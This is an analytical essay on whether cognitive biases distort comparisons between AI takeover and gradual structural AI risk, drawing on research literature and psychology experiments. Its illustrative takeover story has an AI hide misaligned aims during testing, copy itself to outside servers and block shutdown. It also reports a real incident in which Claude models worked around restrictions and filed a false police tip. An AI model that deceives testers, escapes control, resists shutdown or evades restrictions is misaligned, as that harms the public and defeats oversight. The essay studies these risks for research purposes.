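# Biases in comparing AI takeover scenarios with diffuse structural AI risk

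## What is being compared, and what would count as a bias

Researchers who study the dangers of AI picture catastrophe in two main ways. In a takeover scenario, one or more AI systems seize control from humans through identifiable actions in a fairly short time. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, even if nobody misuses it and no system malfunctions. Work on the two competes for the same researchers, money and political interest, and comparing them relies largely on judgement because neither catastrophe has happened. A takeover has an agent, a date and a plot, all of which a slow loss of control may lack. The question is whether that difference distorts the comparison and, if so, in which direction.

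### Two stories

In the takeover story, a company trains an AI system to run its research. The system has aims its developers did not intend (misalignment), and it hides them during testing. Once the company gives it wide access to company computers, it copies itself to outside servers, breaks into power and communication networks, and blocks every attempt to shut it down. Three weeks after the first copy, no government can remove it.

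In the handover story, firms let AI systems handle purchasing, then hiring, then investment, because competitors who do so earn more. Ministries use the systems to draft rules, and armies use them to plan. No system hides anything, each step has a sensible reason, and most people approve of it at the time. Twenty years later, voters and ministers want people to take back some of this work, but they cannot make that happen because few people still know how to do it, and any firm or country that tried would fall behind the rest.

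Both scenarios end with people unable to recover control, so researchers can hold the ending fixed and ask how the route to it affects someone's judgement. But the routes differ in several ways at once. Unlike the structural route, a takeover is fast, involves a hostile agent, and happens on a day that a survivor could name.

### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a "structural perspective" because they thought the usual division of AI dangers into misuse and accidents missed a great deal. People who study misuse look for a bad actor and people who study accidents look for a faulty system, so both tend to stop at the last step of the causal chain. People who take a structural perspective look further back, at how a technology changes decision-makers' options and incentives.

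Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its schedules interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise had to do it fast and all at once. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions, made under uncertainty, into a very large war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example works as long as this effect was possible. The railways may have made the war more likely even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

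The perspectives differ in how much changing one agent would have reduced the risk. In a case of misuse or accident, a change in one agent (a less malicious user, a more careful engineer) would have made the harm much less likely. In a structural case, changing any single agent would have left the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by a Google DeepMind team that includes Dafoe, defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that would still have happened after a change to any one person's conduct, any one system's aims or any one system's safeguards.

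That test gives different results for the two stories. There would be no takeover if the system in the takeover story had the aims its developers wanted. In the handover story, if any one executive or minister were replaced, the successor would face the same competitors and make much the same choice.

Structural risks can also be sudden. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to find and destroy another country's hidden missiles, even defensively minded governments would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the result could be a war, which is a distinct event. An argument that people neglect dangers with no distinct event therefore applies to the handover story and others like it, but not to structural risk as a whole.

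The boundary with takeover also leaks. Suppose the company in the takeover story skipped its safety tests because a rival was about to launch. Its catastrophe then has a structural cause as well as a misaligned system. Shah and colleagues state outright that their areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything. (Whether "structural" names a category of risks at all, or only a way of looking at any risk, is itself in dispute.)

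### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between two hypotheses about how AI might create an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a single superintelligent system with global reach. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions from many AI systems build up and worsen one another, eroding societies' resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

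In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and eroded rights have already weakened institutions when a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Without this earlier damage, the world would presumably have withstood the same attack.

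So the accumulative hypothesis still ends with an event. In the handover story, society keeps functioning and never collapses, which makes it harder to recognize as a catastrophe for anyone who expects catastrophes to be obvious.

Definitions can decide the comparison before anyone has estimated anything. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, a prominent writer on existential risk, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and sets aside combinations of events that are bad only when added together. This definition excludes slow loss regardless of how likely or bad it is.

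Ord's overall position is less strict than that sentence. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (Aird, 2020), a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, collects passages from Ord's book *The Precipice* that allow for slow catastrophes. When Ord estimates the risk from climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects come much later. Merely locking in the present state of civilisation could also count as a catastrophe. On this reading, the handover story does have a decisive moment, the last month in which people could still have reversed course, though nobody in the story notices it.

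It is also possible to do without the moment. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys a range of definitions, and one of them applies to a stretch of time. Let $V$ be the value of the future, $p_t$ the objective chances at time $t$, and $p^X_t$ those chances adjusted for the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. An existential catastrophe occurs between $t_1$ and $t_2$ if and only if

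$E[V,p_{t_1}]-E[V,p_{t_2}]>\alpha\,(E[V,p_{t_1}]-E[V,p^X_{t_1}])$

where $\alpha$ is a large fraction, say 0.5 or 0.9. In words, the expected value of the future has to fall by a large part of what immediate extinction would have destroyed. Some invented numbers show what this does to the handover story. Let extinction be worth 0, let the future be worth 100 when the handover begins and 10 when it ends, let it lose 4.5 every year, and set $\alpha$ at 0.5. The twenty years together are a catastrophe, since 90 is more than 50. No single year is one: even in the last, the loss of 4.5 is less than a third of the 14.5 that remained. Someone who goes looking for the catastrophic year will not find it.

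### How gradual disempowerment would work

The handover story is a sketch of gradual disempowerment, the best-known structural scenario, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well at present, and give two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to run. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen these systems run without people.

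In the economy, firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems come to do that work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff or close human oversight will lose ground to firms that don't. Employers and workers who expect this won't want to invest in skills that machines will soon supply, which speeds up the change. Household income then shrinks as a share of total income, and firms produce less for households and more for whoever has the money.

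Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now these have needed human hosts, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an idea in circulation without depending on human followers. They could also speed up cultural change so much that people would have no time to learn which new ideas and practices harm them, as they slowly did with spam and online radicalisation.

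States have depended on citizens for taxes, and on human officials, police and soldiers who can refuse an order. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI profits and automated its police would need its citizens even less, and could probably stop a revolt before it started.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another shifts the burden without removing it. If the state taxed the AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living just when it had stopped depending on them. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion to win policies that made them wealthier still.

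In the scenario's milder ending, relative disempowerment, people may be rich and comfortable but have less and less influence over what happens. In the harsher ending, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither ending requires an AI system that seeks power. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual compared with the standard takeover scenario but may still take relatively few years.

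This whole argument rests on incentives and draws analogies from history. How much it proves depends on how strong each incentive is relative to the forces opposing it, and its critics focus their objections there.

### Too little weight, or too much

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin Olive argues that structural risks consistently receive less attention than misalignment and misuse, and suspects the reason is partly psychological. Misalignment and misuse are among the first dangers anyone would think of. They appeal to old instincts about security, and mythology is full of genies and gods who resemble a misaligned AI. Olive thinks this resemblance, which many people count in the argument's favour, is a weakness because it hints that people may be projecting their insecurities on to a new technology.

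The post draws a parallel with the economist William Stanley Jevons, who feared that Britain would run out of coal. That was the natural next thought given heavy use of a finite resource. But because Jevons assumed that Britain would not get past this first problem, he never explored what would follow if it kept burning carbon and growing, so he had no reason to think about climate change or states that depend on oil revenue. Olive worries that "AI will take over" is the same kind of natural next thought.

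This is weak evidence about probability. A danger can come to mind first because it is easy to picture (psychologists call this availability) or because it is large and close, and the order in which people think of dangers does not show which. One failed forecast, picked with hindsight, cannot establish the probability either, and Olive admits to being wary of drawing strong conclusions from such cases. The claim about attention has more support. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar complaint in 2019, and in 2025 Kulveit and colleagues still described the discussion as largely about misuse and abrupt takeover. But all of these writers were asking for more work on the side they described as neglected.

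Others suspect the opposite error, that structural risk looks large because its descriptions are vague. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson (2025) finds their discussion too abstract to assess. Davidson asks how exactly the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose their power when truthful AI advisers could warn them. In concrete cases like these, the pressures no longer seem strong enough to Davidson. Davidson estimates that all humans losing power even though engineers have solved technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

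In the same notes, Davidson then tries to build the strongest version of the scenario, with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and customers who prefer flattering AI systems to truthful ones. This version was more convincing than Davidson had expected, although its AI systems are somewhat misaligned, so it differs slightly from the scenario that received the low estimate. Concrete detail therefore moved one careful reader in both directions, which counts against the view that vagueness only inflates perceived risk.

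The name of a scenario can also be vague. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people often use "gradual disempowerment" for any scenario in which humans lose power slowly, while many readers take it to mean the specific mechanism in the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. A slow loss of power by any route includes a loss by that mechanism, so it must be at least as likely. Readers who hear wide agreement about the broad scenario may mistake it for agreement about the specific mechanism, and Greenblatt worries about this appearance of consensus.

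### Four meanings of weight

Olive and Davidson contradict each other less than it seems, because one is talking mainly about attention and the other mainly about probability. The weight that a risk gets in a comparison can be any of four things:

- its probability, meaning how likely the catastrophe is;
- its severity, meaning how bad it would be;
- the attention it receives in research, news and conversation;
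- the resources, such as money, staff and political effort, that go into preventing it.

The word "risk" can cause confusion because it has several meanings. Kasirzadeh lists four established uses: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. "Structural risk is the bigger risk" can be true in one use and false in another. Suppose someone gives the takeover story a 5% chance and the handover story a 10% chance, and thinks the handover is only half as bad because people in it still live comfortably. The handover is then more probable but less severe, and probability multiplied by severity is the same for both. Whether the two deserve equal budgets still depends on what the next million dollars would achieve in each case.

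Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category" but put them out of scope. They reason that each such risk often needs its own remedy, and that the remedy is often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. This is consistent, because a company can think a danger is large and still assign its engineers to problems they are better suited to solve. A bigger category also need not be a more probable one, since it may just contain more kinds of risk. Counting the paper's pages would therefore show that it gives structural risk little space, but not how probable Shah and colleagues think that risk is.

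Timing can also justify allocating resources out of proportion to probability. Davidson would put off much of the work on gradual disempowerment, arguing that people can understand a slow process as it unfolds and respond with better tools, including AI. Olive thinks people can reduce structural risks only by understanding them well in advance. The two could agree on probability and severity and still disagree about this year's spending, because they disagree about whether people in the handover scenario could still reverse course by the time they saw the need. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about mutual reinforcement, people's ability to do so shrinks every year.

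### Three tests of bias

A bias is a systematic error, so unequal attention or spending is not in itself a bias. Calling something an error requires a standard, and three are in use for judgements of probability.

A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey probability theory. Two things together cannot be more likely than one of them alone, so $P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A)$. The chance that at least one of two things happens cannot be lower than the chance of either, and cannot exceed the sum of their chances. Someone who gives 4% to permanent loss of human control to AI by any route, and 5% to takeover, has made a mistake regardless of what happens. Other cases depend on whether the routes can overlap. Suppose a person answers 4% for any route, 3% for takeover and 3% for handover. These answers are incoherent if the two routes exclude each other, because the total must then be at least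 6%. They are consistent if the routes can occur together and the person gives the combination at least 2%. A takeover can grow out of a long handover, so an investigator has to ask about the overlap before concluding that the person made an error.

Invariance is the requirement that rewording the same event leaves the estimate unchanged. An experimenter can test it by randomly dividing people into two groups, describing one event to them in different words, and comparing the average answers. Each group's answers may be coherent on their own, so a violation appears only when the groups are compared. It is hard to change the wording without changing the event. "An AI system seizes control" and "an AI system copies itself to outside servers, breaks into power grids and seizes control" are different events, and the second is narrower. The loose and strict senses of gradual disempowerment that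 Greenblatt separates are also different events. People who give different estimates within either pair don't violate invariance, and they would usually be right to give different estimates for the loose and strict senses.

Estimates are accurate when they match outcomes. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year, so anyone can check whether it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance. There is no such series of outcomes for permanent loss of control. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover by 2040 a 5% chance and another gives it 20%. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2040, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.19 to 1, because the first had put 95% on that result and the second 80%. If a takeover does happen, there will be no second trial, and perhaps nobody able to score the forecasts. Shah and colleagues observe that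 people cannot wait to see harms this severe happen before deciding how to prevent them, and anyone who wants to grade the estimates faces the same obstacle.

Even the outcome of the handover story is hard to recognize. Aird quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a slow failure in which there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Statistics on the use of AI would not identify such a point. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that many proposed measures fail to distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away, and that a world in which AI writes all the code could be either. Greaves describes an extreme case in a thought experiment. A dictatorship conquers the world and, thanks to advanced AI, can never fall, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still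 hopes for liberation, which is rational given their evidence. Nearly everyone alive would therefore think that a forecaster who had correctly predicted a permanent loss of freedom was wrong.

Tests of coherence and invariance avoid these problems because they compare a person's answers with other answers and don't depend on future outcomes. However, they can't identify which answer to correct. One person can put the handover story at 1% and another at 50%, and both can pass. If a more dramatic wording of the same takeover raises people's estimates, at least one wording has misled them, but it could be the plain one, which may have given them too little to imagine.

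## Whether the easier story to imagine seems more likely

A takeover seems easier to picture than a handover because it has scenes, such as the failed shutdown, while a handover consists mostly of sensible purchasing decisions. If people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, this difference could raise their estimates for takeover and lower them for handover, whatever the real probabilities. Psychologists have tested the general idea for about fifty years and found it partly right. Applying it to AI also requires knowing which story people actually find easier to picture, and that isn't obvious.

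### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone estimating a town's divorce rate, for example, might think of divorces among their acquaintances. This usually works, because people meet common things more often and so recall them more easily. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall.

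In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appears twice as often in first place as in third. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

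Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems to have no precedent, people make up scenarios that lead from the present to the event, and think the event likely if a compelling scenario comes to mind readily. Having thought of one scenario, people may find it harder to think of others that end differently. This part of the paper is the closest to AI, because nobody can count AI catastrophes the way they can count words in a text. But it has no data, and Tversky and Kahneman call it speculation. They say a film about accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely, and their evidence is that many readers "must have noticed" the effect in themselves.

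Two of these speculations suggest opposite biases about AI. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to have great trouble following several factors that change together, and so to consider only simple scenarios in which most things stay the same. The handover story requires firms, ministries and voters all to change in response to one another, so people would tend to miss it. But Tversky and Kahneman also expected people to credit an opponent with less initiative and imagination than they credit themselves, which may be why a mediocre chess player finds so many new moves on switching sides. The end of a takeover is easy to picture, but the steps leading to it may be quite hard to imagine, because the reader has to supply the plan of an opponent who may be much cleverer than they are. A reader who can't think how software would get past the people guarding a power grid may conclude that it couldn't.

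### Dramatic and undramatic deaths

The best-known evidence that availability distorts judgements of danger comes from *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States. In one version, the researchers told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from each of the other 40 causes. In another, participants saw two causes at a time, picked the more frequent one and estimated how many times more frequent it was.

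Participants usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but some of their errors were large:

| Comparison | Participants' judgement | Public health statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases and accidents | About equally many deaths | Diseases kill about 15 times as many |
| Strokes and homicides | About equally many deaths | Strokes kill about 11 times as many |
| Homicides and diabetes | Homicides kill more | Diabetes kills more |
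| Homicides and stomach cancer | Homicides kill more | Stomach cancer kills more |

They also greatly overestimated deaths from botulism, tornadoes and pregnancy.

Lichtenstein and colleagues separated two biases in these answers. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and they also exaggerated particular causes compared with others that were equally common. The first bias would raise any small estimate, however dramatic the story, so it gives no reason to expect a difference between the two AI stories. The second gives a reason to expect people to overestimate takeover relative to handover. According to Slovic and colleagues, the overestimated causes were dramatic and sensational, while the underestimated ones were unspectacular, killed one person at a time and were common in non-fatal form. Takeover shares more of these traits with tornadoes, which are dramatic,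 than with diabetes, which handover more closely resembles. Participants could not avoid these errors even when Lichtenstein and colleagues told them to.

Newspapers may be part of the explanation. Combs and Slovic followed two American newspapers for a year and found about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. With the true death rates held constant, the correlation between people's estimates of deaths and the deaths reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues point out that readers could also influence coverage, because editors may print what their readers already think is important.

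If people can misjudge the ratio between two familiar causes of death by a factor of 11 or 15, the same kind of error could reverse an ordering like Davidson's, which rests on a factor of about ten. But the participants were estimating how often real things happen, and they could remember real cases, although a skewed sample of them. Nobody remembers an AI takeover or a completed handover, so people have to imagine them. Experiments in which people imagine something are therefore a closer match.

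### What imagining does to an estimate

Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Neither group had received new evidence about the election, so this is a failure of invariance.

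Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, one of the prestigious matches played after the season, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record. In each experiment, Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, which did not increase the effect. Earlier researchers had thought that people find an event more likely once they have worked out what might cause it, but in Carroll's experiments imagining the event was enough.

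Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found similar effects when people imagined things happening to themselves. Participants who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another experiment, some homeowners imagined enjoying cable television while others only heard about its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second. This shows that imagining can change people's behavior as well as their questionnaire answers, but the subscriptions are weak evidence about probability judgments, because imagining cable television may just have made people want it more.

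All of these outcomes are easy to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985) describes an experiment on what happens when an outcome is hard to picture. Students read that Hyposcenia-B, a disease the researchers had invented, was spreading on their campus. Half read that the symptoms were low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, which most people can easily imagine. The other half read about symptoms that are harder to imagine, namely a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Within each half, some students only read the description and others also imagined having the disease, which made four groups.

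Students who imagined the easy-to-imagine symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them, while students who tried to imagine the hard-to-imagine symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it than those who only read about them. Headaches are more common than inflamed livers, so the two descriptions might have produced different estimates even without any imagining. Comparing students who were given the same description avoids this problem.

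Experiments on other judgements fit this pattern. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes one in which Rothman and Schwarz asked people to recall either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. Among people with no family history of the disease, those given the harder task of recalling eight felt less vulnerable than those who recalled three, even though they had more reasons to worry. *Fluency of Consumption Imagery and the Backfire Effects of Imagery Appeals* (Petrova and Cialdini, 2005) reports three studies of advertising, which found that inviting people to imagine using a product could make them like it less when they had little talent for imagery or the product's presentation wasn't vivid.

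### From a vague disease to a vague catastrophe

The disease with hard-to-imagine symptoms is the closest match in these experiments to the handover story. "Humans gradually lose influence over their institutions" is about as hard to picture as a vague sense of disorientation. If the result carries over, people who try to imagine that sentence will think it less likely than people who only read it. A campaign that urged people to imagine gradual disempowerment, without giving them concrete details, could then lower their estimates of its likelihood. Asking people to imagine a takeover would raise their estimates of that scenario, at least if they found the whole story easy to picture.

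Several features of the experiment don't apply to AI. The students believed the disease was real and present on campus, so they only had to judge whether they would catch it. With AI, people also have to judge whether the scenario can happen at all. The students were rating a danger to themselves, whereas a handover happens to a whole society, and the person estimating its likelihood may expect to die before it ends. The students also answered soon after a short exercise. Researchers and officials may think about AI for years, during which they will come across many descriptions of both scenarios, some more vivid than others.

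Difficulty imagining an outcome can be evidence that it is unlikely. Someone who looks carefully for a route to an outcome and keeps failing has learned something, because a route is usually easier to find when there are many. The students who struggled to imagine an inflamed liver learned nothing about Hyposcenia-B, because their difficulty came from the wording of a leaflet. Davidson's low estimate for gradual disempowerment came partly from a similar failure to picture it, but for AI the two kinds of difficulty are mixed together. One way to separate them is to rewrite the story more concretely and see whether the difficulty remains. Davidson's own more concrete version was more convincing, which suggests that some of the difficulty had come from the description.

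Climate change is also slow and hard to perceive directly, so it is a useful test of whether imagining a risk makes it seem more likely. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) preregistered their hypotheses and randomly divided 170 students at the University of Bergen into two groups. One group imagined specific episodes in their own future, such as driving on a flooded road. The other thought in general terms about how floods and extreme temperatures might become more frequent. Imagining specific episodes made no detectable difference to how the students rated the risks. On a scale from 1 to 7, the imagining group rated the personal risk from floods at 4.75 and the other group rated it at 4.89. For extreme temperatures, the ratings were 6.16 and 6.07.

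This result is weaker evidence against the earlier experiments than it may appear, because Bø and Wolff asked a different question, "How risky is it if you experience more floods". The "if" grants that the floods happen, so the answer is closer to a judgement of severity than of probability. They asked about severity partly because people judging risk often pay more attention to it. The result therefore gives some reason to doubt that imagining a catastrophe makes it seem worse, but rather little reason to doubt that imagining it makes it seem more likely. The sample was also too small to give a good chance of detecting effects much below half a standard deviation.

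Bø and Wolff wanted to test whether imagining matters more for hazards that are hard to picture, but they could not because the students found floods and extreme temperatures equally hard to picture (4.93 on the scale for both). In their pilot survey of tourists, however, how easily people could imagine the consequences of a climate event correlated at 0.44 with how likely they thought the event was. Availability would produce this correlation, but it could also arise if people find it easier to imagine things they already expect.

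### The trouble with vividness

Vividness differs from ease of imagining, so these results don't show that the more vivid story always seems more likely. Vividness is how concrete, detailed and emotionally striking a description is, and a detailed description can still be hard to picture. In 1980 the psychologists Nisbett and Ross argued that vivid, concrete information influences people's inferences more than pallid, abstract information does. Two years later Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments and found that they mostly failed to show this.

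Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, review attempts to defend the claim that vivid messages are more persuasive. One defence is that the vivid messages in the failed experiments may not have been vivid enough. That would explain why vividness had no effect, but not why the vivid message was less persuasive than the dull one in some experiments. Another is that vividness may work by catching people's attention, which is no advantage in a laboratory where the experimenter has already told them to pay attention. Frey and Eagly tested this in 1993 by letting some participants attend to whatever they liked. The vivid message persuaded those participants less, and it did so again in a second experiment, which surprised Frey and Eagly.

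Smith and Shaffer suspected that Frey and Eagly had used the wrong vivid details for their message. The message was that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because publicity would give terrorists what they want. In the vivid version, the terrorists were "foaming martyrs". A reader who pictures a foaming martyr on the next flight would probably want to hear about the threat, contrary to the message's conclusion.

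To test this, Smith and Shaffer gave 45 students one of three versions of a message about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. In the plain version, alcohol slowed reactions and so caused accidents. The version with fitting vivid details described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", while the one with ill-fitting vivid details described reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Students rated these two versions as equally vivid, but only the fitting details improved recall. Students later remembered an average of 6.46 arguments from that version, compared with 4.18 from the version with ill-fitting details and 4.17 from the plain one.

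Their second experiment, with 288 students, returned to the airline threats and varied the quality of the arguments as well. One of the weak arguments was that panicking passengers might soil the airport carpet. The table gives the average agreement with the message, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Version | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
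| Vivid, ill-fitting details | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, fitting details | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

Vivid details that fit the argument went with more agreement when the arguments were strong and made almost no difference when they were weak. If vividness simply made people believe things, both vivid rows would be higher than the plain one throughout. Readers of the version with fitting details distinguished strong arguments from weak ones better than readers of the version with ill-fitting details. The comparisons with the plain version were clear only among students who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Students who do enjoy it distinguished strong from weak arguments whichever version they read.

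A vivid takeover story may inflate readers' estimates or get them to look harder at the argument, and we can't tell which from its vividness alone. A drawing of an armed robot probably doesn't fit an article on misaligned software, since the argument is about the software's goals and involves no robots. A fitting detail for the handover story would be a minister who wants to overrule an AI system's budget and finds that nobody left in the ministry can draft another one.

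The marketing study *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* similarly concluded that the effect of vividness depends on how favourable the information is that comes to mind. A meta-analysis such as Blondé and Girandola (2016), *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, can pool experiments on persuasion, but if the direction of the effect varies this much, an average over messages that helped and messages that backfired would not show how one particular story about AI affects its readers. Most of these experiments also measured attitudes or memory rather than perceived likelihood, and a person can agree strongly that a danger deserves attention while thinking it improbable.

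### Films, incidents and layoffs

Films make AI takeover easier to imagine than structural risk. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* a ship's computer kills most of its crew, and in *The Terminator* a military network starts a nuclear war against humanity. Fewer well-known films depict structural risk, and even those tend to include a villain. *WALL-E* shows people who have let machines do everything for them, which is close to the comfortable version of gradual disempowerment, but its plot depends on an autopilot that disobeys the captain. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which presents a forecast as a dated story, also make the events they describe easier to imagine.

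Real incidents now also provide examples. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Fortune reported that month, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but the incident is easy to remember and to retell as the start of a takeover because it has a date and involves the police and an AI system doing something its developers did not intend.

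Not all of its influence comes from bias. Models sometimes work around restrictions, which is evidence about misalignment, and people who had doubted this should revise their estimates. The mistake would be to revise them more because the incident was memorable. The murders make the Philadelphia case memorable, but they have no bearing on whether an AI system could seize control of anything. A model that works around a restriction on a dull commercial website provides about the same evidence, though hardly anyone will remember it.

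Discussing a danger can also make it easier to bring to mind, even without new evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s, researchers publicly raised the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape. They received praise at first, but then, in one account's words, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", and leading researchers came to regret having spoken. Something similar might happen to AI researchers who warn about takeover, since takeover is scarier than diffuse structural risk.

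The structural story has examples of a different kind. People have lost work to AI, or know someone who has, and they come across machine-made misinformation in their daily reading. These harms are closer to home than anything that happened on a police website. For a translator whose clients have left, the handover story may be by far the easier one to continue. An engineer who spends the day watching models evade their instructions may find takeover easier. So availability doesn't favour one story for everybody, and an argument that "people" overweight takeover because of films needs to specify which people. (Surveys can show what the public worries about, but worry about lost jobs is not yet an estimate that humans will lose control for good.)

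That last gap is large. Layoffs make more layoffs easy to imagine, but the handover story requires people to become permanently unable to take back control, and a layoff isn't an example of that. Someone could think the early steps almost certain and the ending absurd. An investigator who asks only about "structural harms from AI" will measure beliefs about the early steps, and may conclude that the public gives structural risk a lot of weight even if it gives the catastrophe almost none.

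Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that most of the papers treated AI in speculative and human-like terms, and that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, which they want researchers to pay more attention to. But their search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which describe takeover scenarios, and they ran the search in September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. A search like that would have found mostly takeover papers even if other researchers were writing about structural risk under other names. The review supports only the narrower point that people who write about existential risk from AI have tended to picture an agent.

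### Disasters that have never happened

Availability could also make people underestimate how likely both stories are. In a 1962 study of people who lived and worked on flood plains, the geographer Robert Kates described them as prisoners of their experience. The largest flood they had recently seen seemed to limit the losses they prepared for. Tversky and Kahneman, and later Slovic and colleagues, cite Kates on people's inability to imagine floods unlike any that had already occurred.

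In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people seem to treat the small hazards they know as an upper limit, rather than reasoning from them to the possibility of large ones. For example, a town that often has minor floods prepares only for minor floods. If dams stop those floods, the town may build on the flood plain and take no precautions against flooding. Humanity has never gone extinct, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of extinction.

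An incident could therefore raise or lower people's estimates. The false police tip could make takeover seem more likely, because it is an example of an AI system misbehaving. It could also make takeover seem less likely, by teaching people that misbehaving AI systems cause only minor embarrassment and that somebody catches the mistake. Layoffs could similarly make the handover story seem less likely, by suggesting that the worst AI can do to society is cause a bad labour market, of the kind earlier generations recovered from. Both effects are plausible, so the incident alone can't explain why an estimate is high or low. To test which effect occurs, an experimenter would have to show one group the incident and then ask separately about the likelihood of further small incidents and of permanent loss of control. Kates's work on flood plains suggests that the first estimate would rise much more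 than the second.

It is also partly reasonable to treat unprecedented events as less likely. A century without a great flood is evidence that great floods are rare on that river. It is much weaker evidence if somebody has just changed the river's course, and people who worry about AI think something similar has happened. The absence of past extinctions is even weaker evidence than the absence of great floods, because nobody would have survived an extinction to observe it. None of this favours takeover over handover, since neither has happened.

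### Too much like a film

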